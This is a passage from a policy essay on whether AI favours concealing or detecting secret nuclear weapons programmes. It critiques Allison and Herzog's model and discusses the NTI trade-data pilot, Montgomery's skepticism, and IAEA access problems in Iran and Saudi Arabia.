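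His answer leaves open the narrower question of how the IAEA can justify findings that software has influenced. Software that ranks information affects where inspectors look, and therefore what they find. The IAEA could show that each finding is supported by evidence that doesn't depend on the software. However, much of that evidence is confidential, so other governments may have to trust the agency without seeing it.

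### One weak source or four

An invented example illustrates how much a successful forgery could matter. Suppose satellite images, publications, trade records and physical samples each have a 50% chance of exposing a secret programme, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss it is 0.5^4, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 94%. If AI-assisted deception cut the chance for some of these sources to 10%, the combined chance of exposure would fall.

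| Sources weakened to 10% | Chance that at least one exposes the programme |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 89% |
| Two | 80% |
| Three | 64% |
| All four | 34% |

A forger gains little by spoiling a single source, because even if that source became useless, the other three would still expose the programme 88% of the time.

This reassurance depends on the sources failing independently, and shared data or software makes it more likely that they fail together. A false news story may be repeated in a company database and then in a research paper, so that it looks like three pieces of evidence. One language model might summarise the publications, rank the trade records and describe the images, so that a single flaw affects all of them. The IAEA's plan to combine its data on one platform would help analysts, but a breach could affect more of the evidence at once. In the example, an 8% chance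 of a failure that weakens all four sources does about as much damage, on average, as weakening one source for certain.

The best protection against forged images is evidence that reaches the IAEA by separate routes. If the agency buys images directly from several satellite companies, a forger has to get the same false scene into several archives and make it match radar or thermal images of the site. Authenticated cameras offer another route, but only where the IAEA has installed them. Parada and colleagues suggest using AI to look for signs of manipulation in images. This would help most if the detector used different data and software from the tools it is meant to check.

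Physical samples are the hardest of the four sources to counterfeit with AI, but even with a good laboratory, inspectors need leads on where to take them. If those leads come from the other three sources, and each source's chance of producing one falls from 50% to 10%, the chance of getting at least one lead drops from 88% to 27%.

Verification also depends on the state letting inspectors in. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that satellite images in February 2026 showed regular activity at Iran's bombed enrichment sites, but inspectors without access could not tell what it was. By September, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for over a year. Iran needed no AI to block verification, but the loss of access leaves the IAEA more dependent on satellite images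 and other outside information, the evidence that AI can most easily imitate.

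## Models and arguments about which side AI favours

Few researchers have tried to quantify the contest between hiding a nuclear weapons programme and detecting one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) presents a mathematical model of this contest and concludes that detection could fall far behind concealment if AI improves fast enough. Allison and Herzog call the model a "heuristic framework" and do not offer it as a forecast, so it is mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to that conclusion.

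They argue that companies improve general-purpose AI because customers want help with coding, mathematics and science, and that a state could use the same capabilities in a weapons programme. Detection tools have few customers, and governments tend to improve them only after a shock. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of A.Q. Khan, who ran a Pakistani network that sold centrifuge technology abroad, led to better analysis of trade data. Even a promising algorithm may sit unused for years while an agency validates it and negotiates with states over sovereignty and commercial secrets.

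### How the model works

The model has two scores. *P* stands for how well a state can conceal a programme, and *D* for how well the rest of the world can detect one. *P* starts at 20 in 2025 and follows an S-curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off at 120:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is the number of years since the start and *g* is the growth rate. Allison and Herzog base *g* on doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months for slow, medium and fast AI progress.

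*D* starts at 50 and rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. In an alternative version, governments invest heavily and early, and *D* rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. The gap between the scores determines the chance of detecting an attempt to build a weapon in secret:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(*k*(*P* − *D*)))

The constant *k* is 0.4, or 0.6 with the extra investment. At 0.4, the chance of detection is about 98% when detection leads by 10 points, 55% when the scores are level and 12% when concealment leads by 10. It never drops below 10%, because some chance of discovery always remains. (The article prints an earlier version of the formula with the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved.)

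Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts.

### One sum behind six results

The chance of detection falls so steeply when the scores are nearly level that almost every attempt fails while *D* is ahead, and about 90% succeed once *P* is ahead. All six main results are therefore close to 0.05 attempts a year × 0.9 × the years left in the decade after *P* overtakes *D*.

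| AI progress | Investment in detection | *P* overtakes *D* after | Result of the sum | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Usual | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium | Usual | 4.4 years | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fast | Usual | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow | Large and early | 10.3 years | 0 | 0.00 |
| Medium | Large and early | 7.2 years | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast | Large and early | 1.4 years | 0.39 | 0.39 |

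An expected 0.40 undetected attempts in the decade corresponds to a 33% chance of at least one. Investment barely changes that figure in the fast case because it delays the overtaking by only about four months.

The rate of attempts is constant in these six results. In further runs, states notice that concealment is ahead of detection and try more often, up to four times the original rate. The expected number in the fast case then rises to 1.44, or 0.90 with investment. Investment helps more here because it keeps the gap smaller, so fewer states are tempted. The fourfold limit is one of the assumptions that affect the results most, but Allison and Herzog chose it because it seemed plausible and say that no precedent supports it.

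### What the assumptions decide

Concealment eventually overtakes detection in Allison and Herzog's model because they set its ceiling higher than detection can reach. *P* can rise to 120, while *D* never exceeds 82, even with heavy investment. They tested ceilings from 100 to 140, all above 82. With a ceiling of 70, the same equations give about 0.04 undetected attempts in the fast case with investment, instead of 0.39. Limits on materials and the laws of physics are good reasons to have a ceiling, but they don't establish whether it should be 70 or 120.

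The most hopeful result depends just as much on the length of the period modelled. With slow AI and heavy investment, the expected number of undetected attempts is close to zero over ten years, but the chance of detection falls to about 80% by the end of year ten, and *P* would overtake *D* about four months later. Over fifteen years, with no further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.21, more than the ten-year figure with no investment.

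The starting point is also more favourable to inspectors than it looks. Allison and Herzog say they chose *k* to match the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. But detection starts 30 points ahead, and at that lead the formula gives a chance of more than 99.999%. A lead of about 5 points would give 90%. The IAEA's 90% target also applies to checking declared material, not to finding a secret plant.

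The attempt rate has a similar weakness. To check it, Allison and Herzog take the four secret programmes uncovered since 1991, exclude the two that began before then, and get 0.06 attempts a year. The count omits undiscovered programmes, so it can only give a lower limit.

A more basic problem is that each attempt faces detection only once, whereas real programmes last for years and give inspectors and intelligence agencies repeated chances to detect them. A ten-year programme with an independent 10% chance of exposure each year would have a 65% chance of being exposed at some point.

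This affects one of the article's main recommendations, to raise the minimum chance of detection, for example by sampling the environment more widely. Allison and Herzog write that raising it from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast cases. In their formula, the increase lowers a factor of 0.9 to 0.85, a cut of about 6%. But if the minimum applied separately in each year of a ten-year programme, the chance of escaping detection would fall from 35% to 20%. The recommendation may therefore be more effective than it appears in the model.

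### How fast is fast?

The seven-month doubling time already looks slow compared with some recent measurements of AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involved software.

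Using 3.6 months in the model would raise the ten-year figure only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. *P* would overtake *D* after about seven months, before the first upgrade arrives. With a constant rate of attempts, the ten-year figure could never exceed 0.45.

Neither doubling time measures concealment. A model that can complete a week-long programming task instead of a day-long one may let a secret programme use fewer engineers without making its plant or uranium easier to hide. Nobody knows how to convert longer software tasks into points on Allison and Herzog's scale. In their fast case, which starts in 2025, concealment overtakes detection in 2026, but no observation could confirm or refute that because neither score has a unit.

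### Investing in detection sooner

Allison and Herzog propose a "Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative" that would bring together governments, the IAEA, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, and technology companies. It would fund prizes and prototypes, deploy promising tools faster, and pay teams to look for new ways to evade detection so that inspectors could respond early. They also want the IAEA to review regularly whether to adopt new methods. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* complains that treaty members sidelined AI-driven monitoring and other detection technologies at their 2025 preparatory meeting.

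The case for upgrading early is reasonable, but the model supports it unevenly. Allison and Herzog say that when AI progress is steep, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than doubling its size. In the fast case, moving the first ordinary upgrade from year three to year one delays the overtaking by less than two months, and doubling its size has no effect. In the medium case, the advice is wrong for that upgrade, because doubling its size delays the overtaking by about six months, while making it earlier doesn't delay it at all.

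For fast AI progress, they put more hope in export controls, limits on releasing powerful models, and security guarantees that give states less reason to want a bomb. In the model, slowing AI from the fast path to the medium one would cut the expected number from 0.40 to 0.26, but the model doesn't cover whether any of these policies could slow AI that much.

### The optimists' case

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, reached nearly the opposite conclusion before today's language models existed. Its *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group that investigates illicit networks. The two organisations used machine learning to search public trade data for companies that might be involved in illicit nuclear trade.

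Automating data preparation saved analysts hundreds of hours and helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and other entities as earlier manual work. Machine learning found 50 new leads in more than four million records. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities the project had identified to an export control list. Based on these results, NTI suggests that in the future "it may be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection".

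The ten listings are better evidence than most AI projects in this field can offer, because a government acted against companies the method had found. They support the claim that analysts can find more than they used to. Justifying the word "impossible" would require knowing how many illicit buyers were in the four million records and how many the software missed. A secret programme that made more of its own parts would also leave fewer records to search.

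There is also a physical argument for optimism, which is that better planning does not remove the need to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and production gives off signals. Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Such heat probably helped to reveal Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment site in North Korea. Printing parts also creates new purchases to watch for, such as the special metal powders it requires.

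Allison and Herzog partly agree. They describe producing bomb material as the step that monitors have the best chance of seeing, and assembling the weapon as much harder to observe. They write that combining thermal images with AI has shown early promise, but that automatic detection remains difficult because states deliberately obscure the signals. Centrifuge plants are also harder to spot than older kinds of enrichment plant. Physical traces limit what AI can hide, but they help less when a state already has the material.

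### Can states make use of AI?

Montgomery expects AI, 3D printing and better satellites to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A state has to obtain a new technology, get it working and fit it into a large, complicated programme. Much of the skill this requires is "tacit", meaning people learn it by practice and cannot write it down. Other governments then respond with export controls, sabotage or closer monitoring.

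The main example is Khan's network, where nuclear weapons should have spread most easily. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and his network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. By one estimate that Montgomery cites, Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for programmes that developed simpler machines themselves. The network's customers bought the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying components to Libya. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea had more success than the other customers because it chose a better design and made its own parts, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

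Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from centrifuge parts because it may supply some of the missing tacit knowledge, by guiding less experienced staff through a problem, and because most states already have people who use it every day. They compare these users to Ukraine's hobbyist drone racers, who became the core of the army's drone operations.

The reply is fairly convincing about technical skill, where AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, but less so about the other obstacles. Pakistan's plutonium and uranium programmes competed with each other, Khan had little or no oversight, and Libya may have wanted its programme mainly as a bargaining chip. A better technical adviser would not have solved these problems. Drones are also cheap and quick to test, so they are a poor guide to how fast an enrichment programme could make use of a new tool.

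Export controls and inspections became stronger after Iraq and the Khan network, which Montgomery takes as a sign that the system corrects itself. Allison and Herzog argue that it does so only after someone has evaded the controls. Which reading is right for AI depends on whether the first serious case is discovered in time. The Khan network may not be typical, because American and British intelligence had penetrated it well before they shut it down.

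### Access before analysis

Better analysis may matter less than inspectors' access. Detection only improves in Allison and Herzog's model, but in Iran it collapsed when inspectors lost access in June 2025.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the war with Israel began on 13 June 2025. That is about ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency still used this estimate in its report of 1 September 2026 and could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

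By the latest meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November 2026 in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors account for material between visits. Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). The four governments cited the IAEA's Director General as saying that no technical obstacle remains.

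AI could help analysts watch tunnels, roads and buildings in satellite images and suggest where the uranium might be, but only inspectors on site can determine how much is in a container and how far Iran has enriched it. Detecting signs of production would not help much either, because Iran has already done most of the enrichment.

The American nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed in July 2026, opens a possible path to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia without requiring the Additional Protocol. It therefore raises the question of inspectors' access before there is anything for them to find. As of 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would come into force later that month, although the new Congress could make it hard to carry out.

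A separate bilateral safeguards agreement gives the IAEA some extra information and access, and the Trump administration considers this adequate. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) disagrees. It argues that the extra rights apply only at sites where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate, do not cover uranium mining or some research elsewhere in Saudi Arabia, and do not let inspectors visit an undeclared site to follow up evidence of secret work. It urges Congress to block the deal or attach conditions.

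If an AI tool found an unexplained building far from any of the cooperation sites, inspectors could demand to see it under the Additional Protocol. Under the Saudi terms, the IAEA would have to ask the government for a visit or seek a special inspection, a step it never took in Syria.

The chance of confirming a secret site is roughly the chance of finding a lead multiplied by the chance that inspectors get access. If a state refuses all access, better analysis does not raise the chance of confirmation, though strong evidence makes the refusal harder to defend. In Saudi Arabia, AGSI notes, any enrichment depends on the outcome of a two-year joint study, so there is still time to improve inspectors' chances of access.
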